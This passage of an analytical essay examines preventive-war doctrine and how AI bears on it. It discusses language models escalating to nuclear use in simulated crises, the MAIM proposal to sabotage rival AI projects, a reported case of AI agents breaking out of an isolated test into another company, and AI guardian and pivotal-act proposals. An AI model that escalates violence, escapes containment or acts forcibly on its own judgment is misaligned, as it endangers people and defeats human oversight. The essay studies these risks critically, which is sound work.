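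A defender of preventive war can ask how many wars are too many, since Britain and France might have prevented a much larger war by fighting Hitler early. Luban answers that no experiment can settle the question, but that in the twentieth century the states that treated war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because those states were mostly seeking conquest, and a cautious government trying to prevent an attack might behave differently. His argument about rivals is better because it does not depend on anyone wanting conquest.

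### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban would allow preventive war against a rogue state, which he defines as one that is militaristic, has an ideology that favours violence, has acted on it before, and is building up the means to threaten others. His model is Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. He argues that such a state is so likely to attack that its victim may treat the attack as imminent, if imminence means high probability rather than nearness in time. He suggests a probability threshold of, say, 80 per cent.

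A government could not reach this threshold by adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one attack exceeds 80 per cent after just over 15 years. Luban thinks calling such an attack imminent would make the word meaningless, because a yearly chance of 10 per cent suggests the enemy does not currently intend to attack. He requires evidence of the enemy's record, policies and probable intentions.

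He also says that only the potential victim has the right to attack. Iraq under Saddam Hussein fits his description of a rogue state, but he thought its expected weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, not the United States. In his view, Iran and Israel might have had a right to attack Iraq, but the United States and Britain did not.

Shue's account of Schelling partly supports the exception. The fear of a first strike increases the danger only if the enemy would otherwise hold back. Shue calls enemies "predatory" if they will attack as soon as they can, whatever anyone else does. Threatening such enemies with a first strike gives them no new reason to attack, although it might make a patient enemy desperate.

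Such an enemy is hard to identify. Shue knew of no government in 2005 that was unconditionally committed to attacking the United States, yet the Bush administration was calling several governments rogue states. If a government puts the wrong country on its list, or keeps the list vague, it gives countries that had no plan to attack a reason to do so. A government could also easily misuse Luban's test, as the case of Iraq shows. Iraq had the record and the ideology, and in 2003 many governments wrongly believed it had the weapons. A bad record makes people more willing to believe weak evidence about what a state is doing now.

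### Walzer's sufficient threat

Michael Walzer relied on current behaviour. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he drew the line at a "sufficient threat", which would allow a state to strike earlier than Webster did but would still rule out most preventive wars. He set three conditions:

- The enemy shows a manifest intent to injure.
- It is actively preparing, to a degree that makes this intent a positive danger.
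- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

These conditions would rule out attacking a rival merely because it was growing stronger. They also let the rival stay safe by stopping its preparations or withdrawing its threats. Luban's rogue state cannot change its past, so Walzer's test gives it a better reason to behave well.

Walzer's test can still permit a war against a state that is bluffing. Suppose a government threatens its neighbour and masses troops to win a concession. The neighbour sees hostile intent and active preparation, and its position worsens each day it keeps its reserves under arms. A strike by the neighbour could meet all three conditions even though no attack was coming. Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, believes that Israel's attack in 1967 met standards of this kind. But Begin later doubted that Nasser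 had intended to attack, which suggests that the test may permit a strike when waiting would not have led to war.

The test also gives little help against a hidden weapon, the case in the last row of the table, because the victim may never see the preparations. It does improve on imminence when an army is gathering in plain sight.

### An accountable body to authorise force

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, concentrate on who should make the decision. They start from the basic human rights of everyone, not the security of one country, so their scheme would also cover force to prevent expected atrocities. A state that wanted to use preventive force would have to follow several steps:

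1. It signs a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting the conditions for permission to use force.
2. It presents evidence to the Security Council before acting.
3. It agrees in advance that an impartial body will examine the case afterwards.
4. That body checks whether the claims made for and against force were accurate, and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, the states that used force or the states that opposed it face penalties.

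If the Security Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with similar safeguards. Permanent members might also be less willing to use their veto without good reason if they risked losing control to this coalition.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipate some obvious ways to escape the penalties. A powerful state might agree to pay compensation and then refuse, so they suggest making it deposit the money beforehand, as in the agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member might veto the findings against it, so the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the investigation as procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed.

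Holding the opponents of a strike accountable is the most original part of the scheme. At present, a government that blocks action faces no formal penalty if a disaster follows. But an investigation cannot treat both sides equally, because an attack would show that the opponents were wrong, while after a strike nobody can observe whether the target would otherwise have attacked. Investigators could still establish whether a weapon existed and whether officials lied about it, which would have been useful after the invasion of Iraq.

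The coalition of democracies creates a more serious problem. Buchanan and Keohane quote I. L. Claude's comparison of the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", which stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If Russia or China vetoed an attack on one of its allies and the coalition approved it anyway, the scheme could help start a war between nuclear powers, and a careful investigation would come too late to help. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later returned to the Security Council's legitimacy and to ways of supplementing it.

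### Doyle's four standards

Doyle proposed a similar role for the Security Council in his 2008 book *Striking First*, but he would let a single state act if the Council wrongly refused. Banta (2018) calls his scheme and Buchanan and Keohane's the most sophisticated proposals for what he terms cosmopolitan preventive war. Doyle thought the Caroline test allowed almost nothing. The only case he found that came close to meeting it was the Dutch action against Japan on 8 December 1941. He also thought the Bush Doctrine allowed far too much, and offered four standards to guide decisions between the two:

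- Lethality is how much harm the threat would do if nobody removed it.
- Likelihood is the chance that this will happen, judged partly by how the threatening state behaves.
- Legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and careful deliberation.
- Legality asks whether the threatening state has broken the law, and whether the response stays as close to the law as it can.

Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* describes lethality as a measure of the harm to lives and goods, which is multiplied by likelihood to give the expected harm. Doyle does not decide by expected harm alone, because his other two standards can still rule out a strike. He thinks the 1962 quarantine of Cuba was justified but an invasion would not have been, because a blockade does less damage to a country's independence. He opposed the invasion of Iraq because sanctions were already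 working.

In the Carnegie Council debate, Doyle applied his standards to a case in which a group has attacked American targets before, says it will do so again and has bought a nuclear weapon. The country sheltering the group refuses to act. Doyle wants the president to ask Congress for permission to take the case to the Security Council, and then to present the evidence there. If a permanent member vetoes action without good reason, the president should ask Congress for a declaration of war, make a last attempt at diplomacy and then order a limited strike. An American commission and an international one would investigate afterwards.

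The Cato Institute's *Striking First*, a review of the book, criticizes the four standards for lacking a procedural test. The steps he described in the debate partly answer this criticism, but they still let the state that wants to strike decide whether the veto was unreasonable, and its legislature may be as frightened as its government.

Koh mainly objects that a government could make almost any case fit the four standards. He had joined American talks with Kim Jong-il in 2000. He said a clever lawyer could have used Kim's weapons and threats to argue for bombing North Korea the day the Americans left, but years of diplomacy followed instead.

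Koh would keep a complete ban on unilateral preventive strikes, with no exception written in advance. He compared a leader facing an extreme danger to a driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children. The driver breaks the law and then argues in court that it was necessary. Koh argues that because the driver knows the act is illegal, he will do it only when he must and stop as soon as he can.

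Doyle replied that he was also describing how to break the law, and that he wanted leaders to argue their case beforehand instead of looking for excuses afterwards. He is right that debating a strike beforehand may prevent it. But the law can require a government to present its evidence without promising that it may strike if it loses the vote. Koh's ban and Doyle's procedure are therefore compatible, and together they are better than a permission that each government interprets for itself.

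Koh's comparison also has a weakness, because the driver expects to face a judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any penalty there. Under Koh's rule, a government facing a vast and hidden danger could still strike and plead necessity, but so could a powerful government with a poor case, which would have much less to fear from the verdict than the driver does.

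## What changes when AI supplies the forecast or is the threat?

A government that decides whether to go to war by weighing expected harm needs good forecasts, but people forecast wars badly. If AI could reliably distinguish a 4 per cent chance of attack from an 8 per cent chance, governments would have more reason to trust these calculations and less reason to keep a fixed rule such as imminence. AI may also give governments a new reason to fear a rival, because a country with far more capable systems might gain a lasting advantage.

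### What a machine could predict

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), Deeks, Lubell and Murray expected governments to use machine learning when deciding whether to fight. Machine learning software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so it might estimate how likely a military build-up is to end in an attack and how much damage the attack would do. It might also compare responses, for example by calculating that bombing one command centre would be more effective at stopping an attack than bombing a missile site. The three lawyers doubted that leaders deciding on war are as careful about false positives and false negatives as health officials, who routinely work out the effects of both.

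Software can learn to recognise a cyberattack in progress by the unusual traffic it often produces. A foreign government's decision to attack is much harder to predict, because it depends on domestic politics, economic interests and psychology as well as troop movements. Governments also threaten force that they do not intend to use, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s.

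The software would also have few examples to learn from. Deeks and colleagues point out that other states have recognised relatively few incidents since 1945 as armed attacks, and that these differ so much that comparing them may be useless. First strikes make the record worse because they prevent anyone from learning whether the other side would have attacked. Israel struck Egypt first in 1967, so a programmer cannot label that crisis as either an attack or a false alarm.

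Alarms are also unreliable when the event they predict is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack follows one tense month in 1,000, and that a system detects 95 per cent of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the months that no attack follows. In 100,000 tense months there would be 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 4.5 per cent of the time. To reach the 80 per cent certainty that Lubell suggested for a nuclear attack, the system could raise a false alarm in no more than about one in 4,200 of the months that no attack follows. Developers could check the false-alarm rate against many years of peace, but they would have too few attacks to check the detection rate.

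Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, cites Israel's Lavender system as a warning. Lavender rated how likely Palestinian men were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, an easier task than forecasting an attack, and in testing it apparently produced false positives in 10 per cent of cases.

An enemy could also try to cause a false alarm. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker that takes over computers in a third country and uses them to attack a state with automated defences. If the attacker adds forged videos and fake communications, the defending state may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

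### Can a government justify a war that it cannot explain?

A state that claims self-defence has to justify it to others, as Britain had to in the Caroline dispute. Many AI systems are neural networks, whose developers often cannot tell how much satellite images, spies' reports or social media contributed to a given result. Governments already choose to keep their reasons for using force secret, but a government that relied on such a system might be unable to explain its reasons even if it wanted to.

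Roscini argues that a system would have to show the grounds for its forecast, and that an estimate of a 90 per cent chance of attack would arguably not be enough on its own. Deeks and colleagues suggest that software could list its evidence, such as images of troop movements, signs of stockpiling and the rival's past behaviour. The list would help officials notice what the system had missed. It would also let a government present the evidence to other states, which could then judge it without trusting the software.

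AI forecasts are hardest to explain where AI might be most useful. A system might detect an attack from thousands of weak signals, none of which would persuade anyone alone. Its developers could instead point to a long record of correct warnings, but such a record is hard to build because attacks are rare.

Officials may also defer to the machine, because people tend to trust automated systems even against their own judgement, and because overruling a correct warning of war would be a terrible mistake. Roscini recalls the officer on a Soviet submarine in 1962 who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges exploded nearby. The officer rightly doubted that the explosions proved war had begun. An officer in his position might find it harder to refuse if a screen showed a 97 per cent chance of war.

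AI could make the law stricter in one respect. A state has to judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, so Roscini thinks better tools could raise the standard. A government that had a system able to find peaceful alternatives would struggle to justify not using it.

### Should better forecasts permit earlier force?

Grimal and Pollard argued in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) that AI should be able to lawfully authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. They acknowledged that the law does not generally allow this and called their conclusion controversial. Much of their article concerns propaganda and other attempts to influence an enemy's population, but they apply the argument to self-defence in general.

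Grimal and Pollard begin with the problem that a government can hardly call preventive war a last resort in 2021 if a machine predicts that the attack will come in 2029. They would therefore have the machine assess necessity as of 2029, which they think it could do because it would have calculated every move between the two dates. It would also have to account for the aftermath of a war, and could act early if doing so was likely to cause less harm.

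They compare this to a chess engine, which can choose a good move that no human understands. But even the best engines do not calculate every possible game, though chess has fixed rules, two players and no hidden pieces. Players can also test a strange move by playing on and seeing who wins, whereas a government that starts a war on a machine's advice cannot see how the next eight years would have gone without the war.

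Roscini objects that they mistake a probability for a certainty. He adds that even if the forecast were certain, it would not establish necessity, because the government would still have to show that no peaceful measure could prevent the attack. A government that learns of an attack eight years ahead has that long to try peaceful measures, so a better forecast can weaken the case for immediate force.

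Grimal and Pollard could reply that the machine has already predicted that peaceful measures would fail. Predicting that is much harder than predicting that an attack is likely. The machine would have to predict how the rival would respond to offers nobody has made, including one made after the rival's leaders learn that their plan is no longer secret. It would also have to predict that bombing the rival would change the outcome when nothing else would.

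Katie Johnston took almost the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), volume 107 of *International Law Studies*. She argued that even fully autonomous AI has no significant consequences for the law on when states may use force, particularly for the definition of an armed attack. That law is not concerned with how or why a state decided to use force, and an armed attack does not require fault or intention. A missile launch can therefore be an armed attack whether a human or a machine launched the missiles, even by mistake. Johnston accepted that lawyers must consider what imminence means for AI, as they do for any new weapons technology.

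She is right that the definition of an armed attack can stay the same. Her argument does not fully answer Grimal and Pollard, who mainly address how a state may respond to evidence of a future attack, but Roscini's objections do. Until someone builds a system with a long record of correct forecasts about war, AI gives no reason to relax the imminence requirement. Even then, states would still need to try peaceful measures.

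### "No moment for deliberation" at machine speed

Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" is awkward to apply to software that can compare thousands of responses in milliseconds. If the phrase is taken literally, a state with such software could never satisfy it, because there would always be time for the software to compare options. A government might instead argue that an attack lasting milliseconds leaves people no time to deliberate, so the software must be allowed to strike back without them.

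Under Webster's test, imminence depends partly on whether there is time to try something other than force, and a faster computer does not change how long a foreign government takes to answer a demand.

A program that can strike back at a cyberattack within milliseconds can often block the traffic or disconnect the network just as quickly. A counterattack would then be necessary only if these measures failed or did serious damage themselves, such as cutting off a hospital. Deeks and colleagues accept that a state may need to automate some responses, but would limit them to the smallest effect that stops the attack until a person can assess the situation. Otherwise two automated systems could start a war between their countries before either government knew. They compare this danger to the stock market crash of 2010, in which automatic trading programs reacted to one another.

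People also deliberate about an automated counterattack, because they decide in advance when the system may act. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the designers of military technology build legal interpretations and value judgements into it in peacetime. A government reluctant to use force would train its software on different examples from one that claims a broad right of self-defence, and the two systems might judge the same crisis differently. Lawyers can at least examine these choices before a crisis, which they cannot do with a commander's split-second decision.

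Roscini thinks a person must also be able to interrupt an automated response, because the right of self-defence lapses once the Security Council has acted effectively.

### When language models played states

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the largest recent experiment on how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

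The scenarios included a fight over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the enemy would strike first. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

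The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times the accident rule had raised a less extreme nuclear choice to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The headline figure of 95 per cent in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats and preparations, not the use of nuclear weapons. The table does not show which side crossed each level first, so we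 cannot tell from it how often a model struck first.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a fixed final turn. This is relevant to the last-window test because a player that is losing near the final turn is also running out of time to act. Payne cautions that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

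The games also tested how well the models could predict their opponents' moves one turn ahead, rather than eight years ahead. The models' predictions were fairly accurate in open-ended games but included serious mistakes near deadlines. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats concealed a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack.

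Payne cites two earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the researchers described the situation.

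These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide on war, but they do not show how often one would start a real war. The models were playing characters, and Payne gave one of the two states a risk-seeking leadership. No lives were at stake. Every game had a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. There were only 21 games, and no humans played them for comparison. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The reasons a model writes down may also not be the real cause of its choice.

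A military system that only estimated the chance of an attack would also be quite different from a chatbot playing a president. But if its users asked a language model what to do next, Payne's results suggest they should worry most when the model responds as if time is running out.

### The proposal to sabotage rival projects

Governments may also come to fear a rival's AI as they have feared a rival's nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang considered what states would do if one of them tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other states would have a reason to stop it, because that state might dominate them all if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

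Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter such AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. A state might begin with spying, then secretly disrupt the training of a rival's AI system, then turn to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the rival's data centres. To make escalation less likely, they wanted states to agree on what each step would mean and to build large data centres far from cities.

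Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in a legally important way, which makes the comparison between them misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it would have a right of self-defence. Under MAIM, a state threatens to use force first, against a research project. The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A specific threat to bomb a data centre would therefore be unlawful if the bombing would be.

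Secret sabotage is harder to classify. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that cyber operations count as force if they cause physical damage, and that a growing number of states extend this to serious damage to networks or data. Corrupting a few files probably wouldn't be serious enough, but ruining a system that cost billions to train might be.

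### Would an attack on a data centre be self-defence?

Suppose a state learns that its rival will finish training a superintelligent system in three months. After that, the rival could protect the system against any attack. There is no evidence that the rival's leaders plan to use it against anyone, but the state bombs the data centre where it is being trained.

If imminence means nearness in time, a strike to stop a rival from finishing a powerful AI system is unlawful. Even if the system will be ready soon, finishing it is not an armed attack, just as acquiring a nuclear weapon is not. The case for striking is also weaker in one respect than it would be against a bomb programme, because the rival could use the system for medicine or industry as well as war.

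The strike also fails the last-window test as Michael Schmitt first described it, because nothing shows that the rival has irrevocably decided to attack. President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" might alarm a Chinese general, but wanting to win a technological race does not prove a decision to attack.

The Bush Doctrine is the most likely of the three to allow the strike, since it permits earlier action against greater threats, and few threats would be greater than a rival with unlimited technological superiority. The 2002 strategy addressed terrorists and rogue states, so its supporters could argue that it does not cover a race between major powers. But Beijing could use the same reasoning to justify a strike of its own, and American data centres would be obvious targets.

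The tests work less well if the danger is that the rival will lose control of its system. The rival's leaders would not have decided to attack anyone, so there would be no intent for a spy to discover. If the system had already escaped and was about to disable another country's power grid, it might be impossible to recall, like a rocket in flight. In Johnston's view, the harm could still count as an armed attack even if no human intended it. The victim would also have to establish that the rival state was responsible.

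METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them. The break-in shows that an AI system can harm outsiders without anyone ordering it to, though it was far from an armed attack.

Before a system escapes, the danger is too uncertain to meet either version of imminence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not show that a particular training run will lead to an attack.

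### Would states attack anyway?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They note that states have often started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons to doubt that this race would lead to one.

Superintelligence does not yet exist, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may also not stop a programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China, the leading AI countries, would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's working paper on preventive attack, published by RAND, an American research institute, and Peter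 Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

A state would also find it hard to know when to strike. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI capabilities are difficult to measure, even for the companies that build them. A state that waited for proof that a rival was close to superintelligence might act too late, while acting on weaker evidence might risk a nuclear war over an ordinary commercial system. Bombing a building would not erase what the rival's engineers had learned, and they might have copied the system elsewhere.

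These objections make MAIM a poor basis for deterrence, since a threat works only if the other side believes the attacker would know when to act, succeed and accept the consequences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that sabotage need only delay a project. A delay might allow time for an agreement, but it might also persuade the rival to hide its work, as Iraq did after 1981.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a war. The United States risked a nuclear conflict over Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

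In James Fearon's model, leaders compare the expected shift in power with the losses from a war. Superintelligence could cause an enormous shift, but a nuclear war would also cause enormous losses. Nobody can estimate either quantity well, which helps to explain why the outcome is uncertain. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent, and other analysts think that spies would soon erode any lead. If they are right, the shift would be smaller and leaders would be less tempted to attack.

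AI might also reduce the risk of war by making agreements easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced systems could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments, which would directly address the problem in Fearon's model. They advise the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race, since China does not yet appear determined to join one. This is a better policy than threatening sabotage because it reduces the danger from an AI that nobody controls and does not require either government to judge correctly when to attack the other.

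## Which standard could bind an AI guardian?

Some researchers have proposed giving an AI system the job of preventing catastrophes, so that rival governments would not have to judge when to attack each other. The best-known proposals differ on how early the system could act.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that technology was making it easier for small groups to do enormous damage, and that governments could not keep up. He proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep order while researchers worked out how to build much more powerful AI safely, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

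Goertzel's goals for the nanny include preventing the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. The nanny could therefore act against a machine that nobody had used or planned to use, on the same reasoning that underlies preventive war. The wording would also cover technologies that threaten only the nanny, such as a reliable way to switch it off.

He added a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. But the nanny would have to predict their opinion, since nobody would hold a vote. A majority might also approve of a raid on an unpopular minority.

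Goertzel conceded the nanny might misread its goals, which he called "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His partial remedy was to make it listen when thoughtful people thought it had misunderstood, though he admitted it could misread that instruction too. He did not expect it to become a tyrant, because he thought power's corrupting effect was a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general.

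According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligent AI friendly to people. If they are right, the nanny could not give researchers more time to solve those problems. A nanny might also hold off superintelligence for ever, a possibility included in the abstract of Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

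### Yudkowsky's sysop

Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a superintelligent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that would act as the operating system of the solar system. He called it a Sysop, short for system operator. The Sysop would let people live as they liked and stop them only from harming others.

Yudkowsky's argument started from a world with many independent superintelligences. If new ones kept appearing, he expected that sooner or later one would be an aggressor and destroy everyone whose defences were too weak. If defences were unbeatable, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of minds behind them and nobody could intervene. A single system underlying everything would prevent both.

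In a footnote, he gave an example of when the Sysop would step in. A man could use his own share of matter however he liked, but if he tried to build a laser from it and point the laser at a neighbour's home, the system would refuse the command. The Sysop would therefore act no earlier than Webster's standard allows, and its response would be milder than any military strike because the man would lose only the laser.

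The Sysop could wait until very late to use force against an individual only because it would already control everything around that person. In Yudkowsky's sequence of events, the AI sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines before it offers people a choice about how to live, so it would take control of the planet before most of them had threatened anyone.

People would not decide whether to have a Sysop either. In a March 2001 email, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky described the Sysop as a friendly superintelligence that had itself decided on this arrangement. That December, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, he called the scenario a prediction and said the first friendly superintelligence would make the choice. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts his later shift to urging a global ban on superintelligence.

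### Bostrom's preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that some future invention would devastate civilisation by default. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which would mean more than 8,000 attackers in a world of eight billion people.

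To survive such an invention, states would need to intercept "anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction". Preparation starts before an attack is imminent, but it is still an action, and Michael Walzer's test also required it.

Bostrom illustrated the idea with a deliberately Orwellian device called a freedom tag, which everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would feed software that looked for suspicious activity. A human officer would then review the recording and choose a response, such as asking the wearer to explain or sending an inspector. In the few cases where the wearer ignored repeated warnings, the police could arrest them.

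He also described, without endorsing it, a much cruder policy for a world without universal surveillance. The authorities would jail anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expected that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a milder version, the authorities would only keep these suspects away from the equipment and materials needed for an attack.

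Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He calls the dangers of surveillance serious and offers no overall verdict. He suggests, as one safeguard, making a surveillance system work only if several independent parties give permission. Another possibility is to build the system in advance but leave most of its powers unused until an emergency, though he warns that this would still create the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

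### Critch's objections to pivotal acts

Putting an AI guardian in power might itself be an act of aggression. Goertzel accepted that his proposed AI nanny would need either unusual cooperation between governments or one party to install it unilaterally.

In AI safety, a "pivotal act" is a single large action that moves humanity off a dangerous path. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave the example of burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He argued that nothing much weaker would stop a careless company from destroying the world a few months later.

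In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) rejected a common argument for pivotal acts, which concludes that the first group to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) should attack the other projects. He accepted that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, could cause human extinction, and that if the first group let every other project continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe version eventually. But he argued that long before the group had such a system, it could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

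Critch mainly argued that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. Rival companies would learn of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property and safety, so they would race to build a powerful system first. The group planning the act would have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and those people might come to distrust each other. Once the group had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could defend itself.

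He wanted humanity to be able to destroy hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build that capability. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested dividing the work among several states and companies. They could make the internet far more secure and install devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment running rogue AI.

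Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another reader asked how often the system would fire at a harmless machine, and what would happen if the machine were in China or Russia. These are good questions, because sharing out the construction does not settle when the finished system may act.

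Critch's argument about fear also supports a late trigger. If a planned guardian could act on forecasts alone, any competing laboratory would have to expect an attack as soon as the guardian was ready. Limiting the guardian to acting against attacks already under way would give a peaceful laboratory less to fear and less reason to rush.

### Where the comparison with states fails

The law on the use of force was written for states, so applying its tests to an AI guardian extends them beyond existing law. If a government used a guardian to attack another country, the UN Charter would still apply to that government. It is harder to say what rule the designers should build into the system.

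A state may use force in self-defence without asking permission, partly because nobody expects it to accept its own destruction. That reason does not apply to an AI guardian, which defends other people, so collective self-defence is a closer comparison. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not come to another's defence on its own assessment of the situation. The victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help. By analogy, a guardian would need a request or a mandate from the people it protects.

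An AI guardian for all humanity would have to give full weight to the harm it might do to anyone, including people it attacked by mistake. A government that bombs a foreign laboratory may care little about the scientists inside. The case for early force often depends on ignoring harm to the other side, so it would be weaker for such a guardian.

Thomas Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack requires two sides that can each strike first. Once a guardian was far stronger than everyone else, it would not have to worry about being struck first, so one of the best arguments for a fixed rule between states is weaker here. But states that attack without good reason also risk retaliation, sanctions and the loss of allies. Nothing similar would restrain a guardian, so its mistakes could continue until someone managed to turn it off. I think this second effect matters more, because it leaves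 the rule and the people who enforce it as the only protection.

An AI guardian might forecast danger better than governments do, because if it watched thousands of laboratories it would see far more cases than any government sees wars. But closing a project early would hide whether the project had been dangerous, as a first strike between states does with its target. The guardian's errors would also tend to be more alike than those of ministers in different countries, because copies of one system could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

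The most important difference between a state and an AI guardian is that the guardian might be strong enough to intervene late. A state bombs a weapons plant early because its bombs will not reach the plant once it is inside a mountain. A guardian that could disable the weapon at launch would not have that problem. For a guardian as strong as Yudkowsky's Sysop, the last window of opportunity would stay open until the attack itself, so even the last-window test would require it to wait.

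Strength does not help against every threat. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, and an AI that has copied itself onto thousands of computers may be impossible to remove. In these cases the guardian has to act before the release, when there may be little evidence of the threat. Its designers could still let it wait longer by giving it better ways to stop an attack in progress, and they should try that before they permit it to act early.

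### Five possible standards

The table compares five rules for a guardian. Under prior authorisation, the guardian proposes an action and carries it out only if a human institution agrees. If it is banned from using coercion on its own judgment, it gives warnings and leaves any use of force to people.

| Standard | What it misses | Whom it wrongly harms | Can an outsider check the trigger before the act? |
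|---|---|---|---|
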